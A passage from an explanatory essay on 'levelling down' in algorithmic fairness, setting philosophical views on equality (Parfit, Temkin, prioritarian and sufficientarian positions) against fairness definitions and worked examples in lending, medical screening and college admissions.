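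Temkin also argues that the Slogan's implications depend on what makes a life go well. If only conscious experiences count, the Slogan implies that justice and freedom matter only as means to better experiences. If getting what you want counts, then people who deeply want an equal society are worse off in an unequal one, so levelling down is better for somebody. If some things are good for people whatever they feel or want, an egalitarian can add equality to the list. The Slogan may then still be true, but nobody can use it against equality without first showing that equality doesn't belong on the list.

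Parfit and Temkin disagree about how much this matters. Parfit thinks the Slogan is less convincing than the levelling-down objection and can't strengthen it. He concludes that the objection has "great force" but isn't decisive. Temkin seems right that the third premise can't settle the matter, because that premise needs at least as much defence as the conclusion. But the reaction to the blindness example doesn't depend on the premise, and a person can reject the Slogan in the case of the murderers and still see no value in universal blindness.

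The Pareto principle is a weaker claim than the Slogan. Under this principle, an outcome is better overall if it is better for some people and worse for none, but it may still be worse in some respect. Moderate egalitarians can therefore reject the Slogan and still use the Pareto principle to accept Hu and Chen's conclusion that a planner shouldn't always prefer a smaller tolerance. Strong egalitarians reject the principle, so they can't accept the conclusion on those grounds. Temkin also rejects the principle in the case of the afterlives, but his reason is that the murderers don't deserve their good fortune. It would be strange to say that about borrowers who repay their loans or patients whose cancer a doctor finds.

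The principle is also less secure when applied to group averages. In the lending example, strict equality under a group-blind rule led the lender to make no loans, so many applicants lost and none gained. A damaged image classifier, however, will usually classify a few people correctly whom the original got wrong, and those people are better off even if both groups have more errors on average. The case against the damaged classifier is still strong, because nobody can tell in advance who those people will be, and a patient in either group would have a better chance of a correct result with the original. That argument relies on people's prospects rather than on the claim that nobody gained.

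### Priority for the worse off

Many people who call themselves egalitarians may instead hold what Parfit calls the Priority View, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are. He compares the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, prioritarians give extra weight to badly off people because their lives are going badly, and would give the same weight if nobody else were doing better.

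Prioritarians therefore see nothing good in levelling down, but they often favour redistribution. In the lending example, demographic parity gives A 0.40 and B 0.25, and equal utility gives them 0.30 each. If the lender moves from demographic parity to equal utility, A loses 0.10 and B gains 0.05. A utilitarian would oppose the change, but a prioritarian would support it if benefits to B counted for more than twice as much as benefits to A. Both would prefer no rule, which is better for A than either target and at least as good for B.

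Rawls's difference principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. Parfit found three different answers in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* to a choice like 0.30 for each group versus 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B. Rawls prefers the equal outcome in one passage, implies in a diagram that the two are equally good, and implies in another passage that the unequal one is better. Parfit takes the last to be Rawls's real view. People choosing principles without knowing which group they would be in would want the extra benefits for A, because they might be in A.

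A prioritarian also needs to know who is badly off, which is hard to determine. Parfit distinguishes people whose lives as a whole go worse from people who are worse off now and people with more urgent needs. If a model misreads a rich patient's scan, the patient has an urgent need but may have had a very good life. Fairness constraints usually compare groups on one measure from one decision, so the "disadvantaged group" may not be the one a prioritarian would want to help.

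Temkin denies that the Priority View can replace egalitarianism, because it permits enormous increases in inequality in return for small benefits to the worse off. He also uses an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson to show that prioritarians aren't as different from egalitarians as they may think. Prioritarians say it is better to give a benefit to a badly off person than to a well off one, even when the benefit is the same size. So they too think that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much people benefit. That is a fair point against prioritarians who appeal to the spirit of the Slogan, but it doesn't commit them to seeing any value in levelling down.

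### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarians judge a distribution by whether people have enough. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives an example in which ten people each need five units of a medicine or food to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight.

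A lottery for the eight full shares would give everyone an 80% chance of survival. Parfit mentions such lotteries as a way of being fair when a good can't be divided. Equal chances don't require equal results, so a person can care about equal treatment here without wanting everyone to die.

Requiring equal results between groups can mean that people die who could have been saved. Suppose the ten people belong to two groups of five, and there are 45 units, enough for nine people. Strictly equal survival rates would allow only four survivors in each group, so two people would die, even though the five unused units could have saved one of them. A lottery would save nine people and give everyone a 90% chance of survival.

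Hertweck and colleagues argue that real systems always fall short of any ideal, and that we should also check whether the shortfall affects one group more than another. If 95% of people have enough and the other 5% all belong to the same group, something is probably wrong. But a rule requiring the same share of each group to have enough could bring back levelling down, because the easiest way to comply might be to push some people in the better-off group below the threshold. The comparison is therefore safer as a warning sign than as a requirement.

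Crisp (2003) objects in *Equality, priority, and compassion* that the Priority View can favour small benefits to people who are already well off over much larger benefits to others. If a millionaire is slightly worse off than a billionaire, it isn't obvious that the millionaire has any special claim. A sufficiency view avoids this problem, but its defenders have to say how much is enough and why a person just below that level matters so much more than a person just above it.

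The table compares the views on choosing between equal utility (0.30 for each group) and no rule (0.50 for A and 0.30 for B). It treats each group's average as if it were one person's well-being.

| View | Judgement on equal utility |
|---|---|
| Only equality matters | Better than no rule |
| Strong egalitarian | Better in one way, and possibly better overall |
| Moderate egalitarian | Better in one way, but worse overall |
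| Prioritarian | Worse, and better in no way |
| Sufficientarian | Worse if "enough" lies between 0.30 and 0.50, and otherwise no different |

### Standing and respect

Relational egalitarians care less about how much people have than about whether they live as equals, without some being servile and others arrogant. Counting loans or correct diagnoses may not measure this. If equality improves people's standing or self-respect, an outcome that looks like levelling down may have helped somebody.

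Parfit treats power, envy and damage to self-respect as effects of inequality, so this reply supports equality only as a means, not as a good in itself. A relational egalitarian can therefore accept the third premise of the objection and deny the second by pointing to people who gain in ways that a narrow measure of utility leaves out.

Whether anyone gains from levelling down depends on the reason for it. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss several legal cases, drawing largely on work by the legal scholar Deborah Brake. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure. Black and white residents were then equal in having no public pools. Black residents gained nothing materially, and the city had shown them that it would rather have no pools than let them swim with white people.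 This levelling down therefore looks worse if we also consider respect than if we consider only access to pools.

Similarly, a school district kept a student out of the National Honor Society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. After she won her case, the district cancelled the ceremony and left the programme. She gained nothing from winning the right to equal treatment, and may have faced classmates who blamed her for their loss.

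In Benton County, Oregon, levelling down had the opposite meaning. Facing a lawsuit over marriage licences for same-sex couples, the county stopped issuing licences to anyone until the courts decided whether the state's marriage law was valid. According to Brake, gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their equal status. The halt was also temporary, and part of a plan to extend marriage to everyone.

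### When lowering the top helps the bottom

Some goods are worth less to one person when others have more of them. *More on Positional Goods* (Harry Brighouse, 2004) introduces a paper Brighouse wrote with Adam Swift, which defines positional goods as those whose absolute value to a person depends on their place in the distribution. Education is a common example, because employers often choose the best-qualified applicant, however well qualified the others are.

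Suppose two groups, each of 100 equally able school leavers, compete for 100 jobs, and employers hire those with the highest exam scores. Private tutoring raises the scores of everyone in the first group, who get all the jobs. If tutoring ended, each group would get about 50. The second group's education would be the same as before but worth far more to them. Ending tutoring would therefore level down education, but the second group would gain utility while the first lost it.

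People who don't value equality for its own sake can therefore have a reason to equalise positional goods. A prioritarian would support ending the tutoring if the second group started out worse off. Cass (2023) describes this as a reply to philosophers who prefer priority or sufficiency to equality, since their own principles may lead them to support equal shares of some goods.

The argument depends on how positional the good is. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, objects that the argument gives no robust reason to level down. One difficulty is that education also has value that doesn't depend on rank. If tutoring makes better nurses, ending it harms patients, including those from the second group. Cass finds problems with applying the argument to education and wealth, and thinks it works better for a person's status as a citizen, which is what relational egalitarians mainly care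 about.

Positional effects also depend on competition. When a city caps one group's places at a popular school, pupils from another group can take the places this frees. In the hiring example, though, the blind employer hired fewer people and left the jobs unfilled, so nobody benefited. Loans are probably somewhere in between. Refusing a good borrower doesn't usually help anyone else, but if many borrowers are bidding for a fixed number of houses, lending less to one group may lower the price for the other.

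A correct cancer diagnosis isn't positional at all. Missing a white patient's cancer doesn't make a Black patient's diagnosis any more useful.

### The ethical case against levelling down in automated decisions

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most fair machine learning follows "strict egalitarianism by default". Engineers' tools let them easily measure a gap between groups, but not welfare, need or respect. They therefore reduce the gap and treat the result as fairness, though few of them have decided that equality matters more than everything else.

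The paper gives four main reasons to reject levelling down:

- It needlessly harms the better-off group when performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and can cause stigma and weaken solidarity between groups.
- It wastes an opportunity to reduce long-standing inequalities.
- It fails to meet the aims of many theories of justice, including pluralist egalitarianism, prioritarianism and sufficientarianism.

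The first reason is the strongest, because it requires only the judgement that narrowing a gap doesn't justify missing a cancer, not a view about whether equality is good in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues answer an earlier paper by Kuppler and others, which defended equal error rates because there is no obvious reason why some people should deserve more errors than others. That is a good reason to reduce errors for the group that has more, but not to add errors for the other group, whose members don't deserve them either.

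The second reason is harder to assess for software. The city of Jackson closed its pools publicly, and everyone understood why. Levelling down inside a model is usually unintentional and invisible, as the paper says, so people may not see any message in it. It could still cause resentment if patients learned that a hospital had made their results less accurate in the name of fairness. The paper's evidence for these harms comes mainly from court cases, not studies of people affected by algorithms.

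The fourth reason needs a qualification. A pluralist egalitarian can see some good in levelling down, but nearly all pluralists reject it as the overall choice when the benefits lost are large and nobody gains.

Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down might be justified when a law or policy demands strict equality, or when a person values equality above everything else. They also discuss two kinds of social change.

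The first justification is removing an unfair advantage. US colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's sports teams than on women's teams, and most couldn't afford to spend that much on everyone. Cutting the men's budget may be part of finding a level that is fair to both. This justification applies to scarce goods and arbitrary privileges, but not to voting rights or accurate diagnoses, which one group can have without taking them from another.

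The second is protest, as in Benton County. A developer could deliberately make a model less accurate for the better-served group, so that nobody could sell or use a highly accurate model until it worked well for everyone. If that group includes the richest customers, the company would have a strong incentive to improve the model. This might work for a commercial product, but it is hard to defend in medicine, because refusing to release the model would apply similar pressure without having doctors rely on deliberately worsened predictions.

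Both justifications require levelling down to serve a purpose. The usual fairness methods have no such purpose, since they lower a group's results only because that is the easiest way to close the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in fair machine learning. That seems right for the reasons they give, even if equality has some value in itself.

### Disputes about values and disputes about measurement

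People who disagree about a levelled-down outcome may be disagreeing about whether anyone gained. They can check by counting every effect on each person, including respect, competition with others and later consequences, and then asking whether anybody is better off.

| Case | What a narrow count leaves out | Does anyone gain on a fuller count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending private tutoring | A better chance of a job for everyone else | Yes |
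| Suspending all marriage licences | Equal standing, and a later right to marry | Yes, if the plan succeeds |
| Closing the swimming pools | The insult to Black residents | No, and they lose more |
| Lowering recall for white patients only | Probably nothing that helps Black patients | No |

The first two cases are disputes about facts. Evidence about hiring or about how residents understood the county's decision could settle them. Someone who does not value equality for its own sake could end up supporting both policies.

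The measure may also be a poor guide to harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that doctors treat suspected rabies even after a negative test, because wrongly withholding treatment would be so dangerous. A drop in that test's recall would therefore harm fewer patients than the number of extra cases missed. In breast screening, finding more cases can lead to unnecessary surgery, so a lower rate of positive results isn't always a loss. A designer has to know how each kind of error affects people before calling an outcome levelling down.

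Later effects can also change whether equality is worth having. In Coate and Loury's model, parity can end a stereotype or entrench it, so a claim of later benefits needs evidence for each case.

If nobody gains even when every effect is counted, as seems likely when a hospital lowers recall for white patients only, the remaining dispute is about values, and more data won't resolve it. Temkin would say that the equal outcome is better in one respect. Parfit's prioritarian would deny this, but both would tell the hospital to keep the more accurate system. Only a strong egalitarian could advise it to accept the additional missed cancers for the sake of equality, and would then have to justify that choice to the patients whose cancers were missed.

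## Definitions that rule out making every group worse off

Some definitions of fairness protect or raise the level each group reaches, instead of limiting only the gap between groups. Several correspond to moral views that reject levelling down. A minimum rate is close to sufficientarianism, and alpha fairness is close to prioritarianism. These definitions can still do harm if they are based on the wrong measure.

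### Minimum-rate constraints

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality targets with a floor:

rate in group g ≥ r, for every group g

The rate could be the selection rate, recall or precision, depending on which kind of mistake does the most harm. Refusing someone never helps a decision-maker reach a minimum selection rate. Unless places are limited, the decision-maker therefore has no reason to refuse anyone it would otherwise have approved, and no group's selection rate falls. The same is true of group-blind rules, so masked candidates keep their places.

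Mittelstadt and colleagues enforce a floor by adjusting the cutoff separately for each group. They try many combinations of cutoffs and discard any classifier that another beats on both accuracy and the lowest group rate. This method is group-aware, so US law would forbid it in many settings.

They compared floors on selection rates with demographic parity on the Adult data. As they tightened parity, the selection rate for men kept falling. As they raised the floor, the rate for women rose until it reached the men's rate, and then both rose together. When they set the floor at the rate women got under parity, women did equally well under both rules, but men kept their original rate under the floor. Raising the floor to the men's original rate produced parity without lowering either group's rate. Only ordinary demographic parity reduced accuracy for men.

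These results come from the training data, because the pattern was less clear on new data. They show how the two kinds of rule behave, but not how well either would work for new applicants.

A floor usually reduces overall accuracy more than an equality target that leaves the same gap, because the decision-maker can't narrow the gap by lowering the better-off group's rate. In cancer screening, this means more false alarms, which a hospital needs staff and scanners to follow up. A hospital that can scan only 10% of patients can't meet a floor that requires scanning 15% of every group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) found that gaps between groups on the Adult data varied widely as the overall selection rate changed, so a rule tested at one capacity may work differently at another.

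A floor also protects only the quantity it applies to, so a floor on approval rates can still lower every group's utility. Suppose a regulator requires the blind lender in the lending example to approve at least 35% of each group. The lender was approving only H applicants, who make up 50% of A and 30% of B. To reach 35% in B, it now also approves half of the M applicants in both groups, because they cost it less than L applicants would. Approvals rise to 55% in A and 35% in B, but utilities fall from 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.475 and 0.275 because the added loans harm the borrowers. This is strong levelling down. If an M borrower gained 0.5 from a loan instead of losing 0.5, the same floor would raise the utilities to 0.525 and 0.325.

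A floor can also be too high. If it were above about 65%, this lender would lose money and do better to leave the market, so neither group would get any loans. A floor on utility is safer, but here a utility floor of 0.30 would change nothing, and no lending rule could meet a higher one.

### Maximising the utility of the worst-off group

Instead of choosing a floor in advance, a designer can raise the lowest group's utility as far as possible:

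maximise over all available rules: min(U_A, U_B)

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, apply this idea to prediction errors, by minimising the highest error rate of any group. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Give more weight to the groups with the most errors.
3. Train another model with the new weights, and repeat.
4. For each decision, pick one of the trained models at random.

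The method works for overlapping groups, such as those defined by race and by sex, and the models can make decisions without data on anyone's group. However, because the last step includes a random choice, two people with identical records can get different decisions.

No group does worse under the minimax rule than under equal error rates. If an equal-error model gives every group an error of e, the highest error under the minimax model is at most e, so no group's error can exceed e. Diana and colleagues compared the two on COMPAS, a set of Florida arrest records used to predict reoffending. With equal error rates, every group had an error of 38–39%. With the minimax rule, the highest error was about 32.5% and the lowest was 29.5%. These figures also come from the training data.

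A second version minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a ceiling γ, which is a minimum-rate constraint on accuracy. Designers can also apply the ceiling to each group's false positive rate. On COMPAS, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 37% with no ceiling. A ceiling of 5% raised the overall error to 39%, and a ceiling of zero raised it to 44%. Minimising false positives alone would be pointless, because a model can avoid them all by predicting that nobody will reoffend.

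In the lending example, the lender's unconstrained choice (0.50 for A and 0.30 for B) already maximises the lowest utility. But if the lender may use group membership, 0.30 for each group gives the same lowest utility. A profit-seeking lender would still choose 0.50 for A, but a training method might not. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) avoids such ties by protecting the worst-off group first, then the next worst-off, and so on.

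Even without ties, the rule would accept a large loss to A for a tiny gain to B, as long as A didn't become the worse-off group. The rule can also have almost no effect. *OxonFair* (2024) notes that when an ordinary model already has the lowest possible worst-group error, minimax methods return practically the same model.

### The smallest gap that leaves no group worse off

A no-harm rule keeps the aim of narrowing the gap but adds a condition:

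minimise |U_A − U_B|, subject to U_A ≥ U_A⁰ and U_B ≥ U_B⁰

Here U_A⁰ and U_B⁰ are the groups' utilities under a baseline, such as a model trained with no fairness rule. A poorly trained baseline would make almost any method look harmless. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* uses accuracy instead of utility. It finds the best accuracy that any ordinary model achieves for each group, then uses as its baseline the ordinary model that comes closest to achieving both.

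The benchmark then selects the model with the smallest gap among those that do better than the baseline for both groups. If there are none, it accepts a model that does better for the disadvantaged group but worse for the other. If a method produces only models that are worse for both groups, the benchmark selects the one closest to the baseline, because random guessing, which has no gap, could otherwise be selected. Many methods designed to reduce bias didn't reliably beat the well-tuned baseline, but one that combined several ways of altering the training images narrowed gaps without losing accuracy.

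No-harm rules don't always need group membership. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), which concerns rankings, measures each group's level of objections to the decisions and keeps it at or below the baseline. If the original scores don't use group membership, the adjusted ranking rule doesn't either.

A rule that chooses the smallest accuracy gap among models that leave no group worse off than the baseline can still choose a Pareto-dominated model. Suppose the baseline is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for the other. One new model achieves 94% and 83%, and another achieves 90% and 81%. The rule chooses the second because its gap is 9 points instead of 11, although the first is more accurate for both groups. A designer can prevent this by discarding dominated models before comparing gaps.

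*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) trains a separate classifier for each group under both a no-harm constraint and a fairness constraint. When the fairness constraint is a maximum gap set in advance, sometimes no rule can satisfy both. In the lending example, a no-harm condition is incompatible with a maximum utility gap of 0.10.

The rule also entitles each group to keep at least its baseline outcome. If an employer has 100 interview slots and no group may lose any, the employer can't move a slot from one group to another, even if discrimination produced the original division.

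### Alpha fairness

Alpha fairness adds up people's utilities but gives more weight to gains for those who have less. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use it to evaluate parity targets. If uᵢ is person i's utility, total welfare is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

When α is zero, W is total utility. As α grows, W gives more weight to the worst-off person, and in the limit it depends only on that person. At any finite α, W rises when one person gains and nobody loses, so no available outcome can Pareto-dominate the one with the highest W.

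To fill m places with the formula, a decision-maker calculates how much selecting each person would add to W and selects the m people who would add the most. Suppose Ana and Ben are candidates for one place. Selection would raise Ana's utility from 1 to 2 or Ben's from 2 to 3.5.

| α | Welfare gained by selecting Ana | Welfare gained by selecting Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
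| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Ben gains more, but at α = 1 Ana gets the place because she starts with less. The formula can also compare group averages. In the lending example, it ranks demographic parity (0.40 and 0.25) above equal utility (0.30 each) until α reaches just under 3, and below it after that. It ranks the unconstrained outcome above both at every α.

Chen and colleagues found that demographic parity often corresponds to a fairly small α. In one scenario, the disadvantaged group started with lower utility and gained somewhat less from selection, and the decision-maker selected 60% of people overall. Alpha fairness produced equal selection rates at α = 0.83. At α = 1, a common choice, it often results in a higher selection rate for the disadvantaged group than for the other group. An equality target can therefore do too little to help the disadvantaged group, as well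 as cause too much harm.

In Chen and colleagues' mortgage scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan, so the group's selection rate never goes above two-thirds, however large α is. They conclude that alpha fairness "never endorses harmful choices", but this depends on how many people must be selected. If the lender in the earlier example had to make 100 loans, at least 20 would harm the people who received them, because only 80 applicants benefit.

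The results also depend on the utility scale. The formula requires positive utilities, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if any are zero or negative. But this can change who gets selected. If we add 10 to all of Ana's and Ben's utilities, Ben gets the place at α = 1, because the two now look almost equally well off. A designer therefore has to justify the zero point of the scale as well as α. If the designer estimates people's starting utilities from their group, the rule is also group-aware.

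### Rules that each group would prefer

Another approach is to test whether each group would choose the rule it gets over some alternative. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) defines two such tests. Let B_g(h) be the share of group g that gets the favourable decision under rule h, and let h_g be the rule the decision-maker uses for that group.

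- Preferred treatment: B_g(h_g) ≥ B_g(h_k) for every other group k. No group would get more favourable decisions under another group's rule.
- Preferred impact: B_g(h_g) ≥ B_g(h*) for every group, where h* is a rule that satisfies parity. No group gets fewer favourable decisions than it would under parity.

Preferred impact is in effect a minimum-rate constraint, with each group's minimum set to its rate under the parity rule. Zafar and colleagues enforce both tests by jointly training one classifier per group, with approximate versions of the inequalities as constraints. On artificial data, parity reduced accuracy from 87% to 57%. The preferred-impact classifier was 76% accurate and gave both groups favourable decisions more often than parity did. It was also more accurate than parity on three real datasets. Classifiers that had to pass both tests were slightly less accurate than parity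 on the Adult data, perhaps because each group's classifier had less data to learn from.

*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) measures benefit by accuracy instead of favourable decisions, mainly for medical uses. For each group, its own classifier must be at least as accurate as a pooled model that ignores groups (rationality) and as any other group's classifier (envy-freeness). In one example, the same features point to opposite outcomes in two groups. Separate classifiers have an error of 33% for each group, while a pooled classifier that is equally accurate for both has an error of 50%.

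A separate classifier can harm a small group because it has few examples to learn from. Ustun and colleagues therefore split the population step by step, for example by age and sex, and test the results on new data. They discard any split that leaves a group with a less accurate model than it could have had. The number of examples needed per group to guarantee both conditions grows with the inverse square of the accuracy advantage, so an advantage half as large requires four times as many examples.

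These conditions apply to groups as a whole, so some members may still prefer a different rule. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) also reports the share of people for whom the assigned classifier does at least as well as the pooled classifier and all the other classifiers.

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, found a loophole in the test that compares groups' classifiers. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in group 0 and approves everyone in group 1. If group 1's classifier can recognise members of group 0 from their other features, the lender can make it refuse them too. Group 0 would then gain nothing by switching classifiers, so the lender passes the test while excluding the whole group.

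Hossain and colleagues instead compare the decisions each group receives with those the other group actually receives. This closes the loophole but can reintroduce levelling down. If everybody values a loan equally, a group with a lower approval rate will envy the other, so preventing envy requires equal approval rates, which is demographic parity.

A weakness of preferred impact is that the parity rule may be a very low standard. In the lending example, strict parity led the blind lender to make no loans, so a lender that made only one loan would satisfy preferred impact.

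### Measuring approvals or utility

The table applies these definitions to a lender that may use group membership. Each row gives the utilities of groups A and B, first when the definition measures utility and then when it measures approvals. For preferred impact, each group's result is compared with its result under demographic parity.

| Definition | Measuring utility | Measuring approvals |
|---|---|---|
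| Floor of 0.30 utility or 35% approvals | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.275 |
| Highest level for the worst-off group | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.25 and −0.05 |
| Smallest gap with no group's level falling | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.20 |
| Alpha fairness | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.25 and −0.05 |
| Preferred impact | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.25 |

All five definitions leave the lender's original decisions unchanged when applied to utility, because neither group can do better. When they are applied to approvals instead, B's approval rate rises and its utility falls in every row. Raising the lowest approval rate as far as possible means approving everyone, which would cost the lender 88. The no-harm rule harms B more than demographic parity did, because raising B's approval rate to A's 50% takes 20 harmful loans. If the lender also had to be blind, that rule would leave A with about 0.17 and B with nothing.

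Preferred treatment detects a different problem, where one group would do better under another group's rule. Under group-aware demographic parity, the lender approved 80% of A's H applicants but all of B's H and M applicants. B's rule would have given A a utility of 0.45 instead of 0.40, so A would have preferred B's rule. The lender's original rule passes because it was the same for both groups.

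### Gaps that remain

An egalitarian can object that the utility versions of these rules allow an outcome in which A has 0.50 and B has 0.30. If that difference comes from past injustice, a rule that leaves it alone may seem to excuse it. Supporters of preference-based rules accept part of this objection. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that parity is sometimes the goal, and Ustun and colleagues consider parity appropriate for hiring and sentencing, where unequal treatment or results may be wrongful discrimination.

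The main reply is that such gaps may call for changing the inputs rather than the decisions. If a training programme moved 20 of B's applicants from L to H, B would also have 0.50, A would lose nothing and the lender would earn 20 more.

A subsidy could also help, but it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between the groups. Suppose a government made loans cheap enough for M borrowers to gain 0.5 each, and covered the lender's losses on those loans. Utilities would rise to 0.55 and 0.35, but the gap would still be 0.20. To narrow it, the government would have to spend more on B or on problems that are more common in B.

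Institutions can change what they provide as well as whom they select. In medicine, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend accepting more false positives for disadvantaged groups and paying for the extra follow-up, for example through more frequent cancer screening. Baumann worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a system that helps the county offer rental assistance to people before they apply.

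But better data can't close every gap. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that gaps can have three separate causes: errors that no decision rule could avoid, samples that are too small, and models that are too simple for one of the groups. More data helps only when samples are too small, and even then, combining strict equality with low error may require exponentially many examples.

A definition can also hold the decision-maker responsible for the later effects of its decisions. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* limits the gap between groups' average scores after decisions take effect, which is meant to make the decision-maker invest in the lower-scoring group. This addresses the egalitarian's complaint more directly than a floor does. But unless decisions can only raise scores, the decision-maker could also meet the limit by lowering the higher-scoring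 group's scores, so the definition needs a no-harm condition.

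## Choosing a fairness definition by testing and revising it

A lender that adopts demographic parity to help a disadvantaged group is predicting that more equal approval rates will leave the group better off. That depends on whether the extra borrowers gain or lose from their loans. A fairness definition adopted to help people is a hypothesis, and a designer can test it by measuring how each group fares before and after the rule takes effect.

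Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, distinguish between treating a fairness constraint as an end, whatever its effects, and treating it as a means. Someone who thinks it inherently wrong for a doctor to consider a patient's race won't change their mind because of health statistics, though they can learn from the statistics how much harm the principle does. But people usually defend equality targets by saying that the targets help somebody, and evidence can show that this is false.

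### Diabetes screening

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a US health survey of 18,000 adults to test three common constraints. They estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index (BMI), and race or ethnicity. Screening takes patients' time and money, and earlier research suggests it is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. There are enough tests for everyone, so screening one patient doesn't take a test from another.

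With a 1.5% risk cutoff for everyone, a health service would screen about 85% of all patients, but the share would differ between groups. It could equalise the rates by screening the riskiest 85% of each group.

| Group | Screened with one cutoff | Screened with equal rates | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76% | 85% | 9% get a test that isn't worth its cost |
| Black | 88% | 85% | 3% miss a useful test |
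| Hispanic | 90% | 85% | 5% miss a useful test |
| Asian | 93% | 85% | 8% miss a useful test |

All four groups are worse off, which is strong levelling down. The cutoff falls to about 1% for White patients and rises to about 2.5% for Asian patients, and both changes move it away from the point where benefit equals cost.

A rough calculation gives the size of the loss. A break-even risk of 1.5% means that finding one case justifies about 67 tests. Suppose the extra White patients have an average risk of 1.25%, halfway between the two cutoffs. Among 100,000 White patients, the 9,000 extra tests find about 112 cases but would need to find 135 to be worthwhile. If the Asian patients who miss out have an average risk of 2%, then among 100,000 Asian patients the policy skips 8,000 tests that would have found 160 cases, when 120 would have been enough to justify them. The net losses, equivalent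 to about 22 cases for White patients and 40 for Asian patients, are small per person, but no group gains anything in return.

Equalizing false negative rates causes similar harm. With one cutoff, the health service would miss 1.7% of White patients and under 0.1% of Asian patients who have diabetes. Cutoffs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients bring both figures to 0.7%. White patients appear to gain if only missed cases are counted, because that leaves out the burden of testing many more low-risk people.

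The third constraint, blinding, removes race and ethnicity from the model. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, the blind model estimates a 1.15% risk of diabetes and recommends against screening, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. Under the blind model, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a useful test, and about 9% of White patients get one that isn't worthwhile. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues still find blinding easier to defend than equal error rates, because using race in medicine might encourage belief in inherent differences between groups.

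Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found the same pattern in about 15,000 adults from the same survey, but with different rates: 81% of Asian patients and 69% of White patients were above the 1.5% cutoff, compared with the 93% and 76% cited earlier. The size of the harm evidently depends on the sample and the model, so a designer shouldn't borrow figures from another population.

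### College admissions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants for 250,000 college places. The imaginary admissions committee wants students who are likely to graduate and more students from a group whose members have had fewer educational opportunities. Committee members disagree about how to balance the two aims, but all of them would welcome more of both.

The researchers tested five causal definitions of fairness, which ask what would have happened if the college had made a different decision or if an applicant had been of another race. Two of them are:

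- counterfactual equalised odds: the college admits the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share among those who would not
- counterfactual predictive parity: among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

Every policy that satisfied any of the five definitions was strongly dominated, meaning that another policy with the same number of places gave the college a more diverse and better-prepared class. Two of the definitions allowed only a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. In an earlier version of the example, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) reported constrained policies that led to fewer graduates and less diversity than a policy of maximising graduation alone.

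Counting equations explains this result. An efficient policy admits the best-prepared applicants within each group, so with two groups the college has two cutoffs to choose. The number of places gives one equation, and demographic parity adds another. Two cutoffs can satisfy two equations, so demographic parity can be efficient here. Counterfactual equalised odds adds two equations instead of one, and two cutoffs can satisfy the resulting three only by coincidence. Otherwise, to comply, the college has to reject some applicants while admitting less-prepared ones from the same group.

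Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every population, and that it also happens with ordinary equalised odds. Counterfactual predictive parity adds only one equation, but they show it still fails in a common case where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

These results are strong evidence against some definitions but not against demographic parity, which may or may not be efficient in this setting. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) uses a similar admissions model and finds that no efficient policy satisfies predictive parity, while a range of efficient policies satisfies another metric. A college that adopted that metric would still need another reason to choose among them.

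The efficient policies may need a different cutoff for each group, but US colleges are no longer allowed to set cutoffs by race. A policy that is dominated in the simulation could therefore be the best one that a college can lawfully use.

### A programme for patients with complex needs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also tested equality targets on a hospital care programme with room for about 1,000 patients, meant for people who would otherwise have high medical costs. They used a synthetic copy of real hospital records, covering about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients.

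| Rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol those most likely to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

The equality target nearly halved the number of Black patients in the programme. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of high-cost cases among them than among White patients. Making the shares equal meant raising the threshold for Black patients and lowering it for White patients. Demographic parity had the same result.

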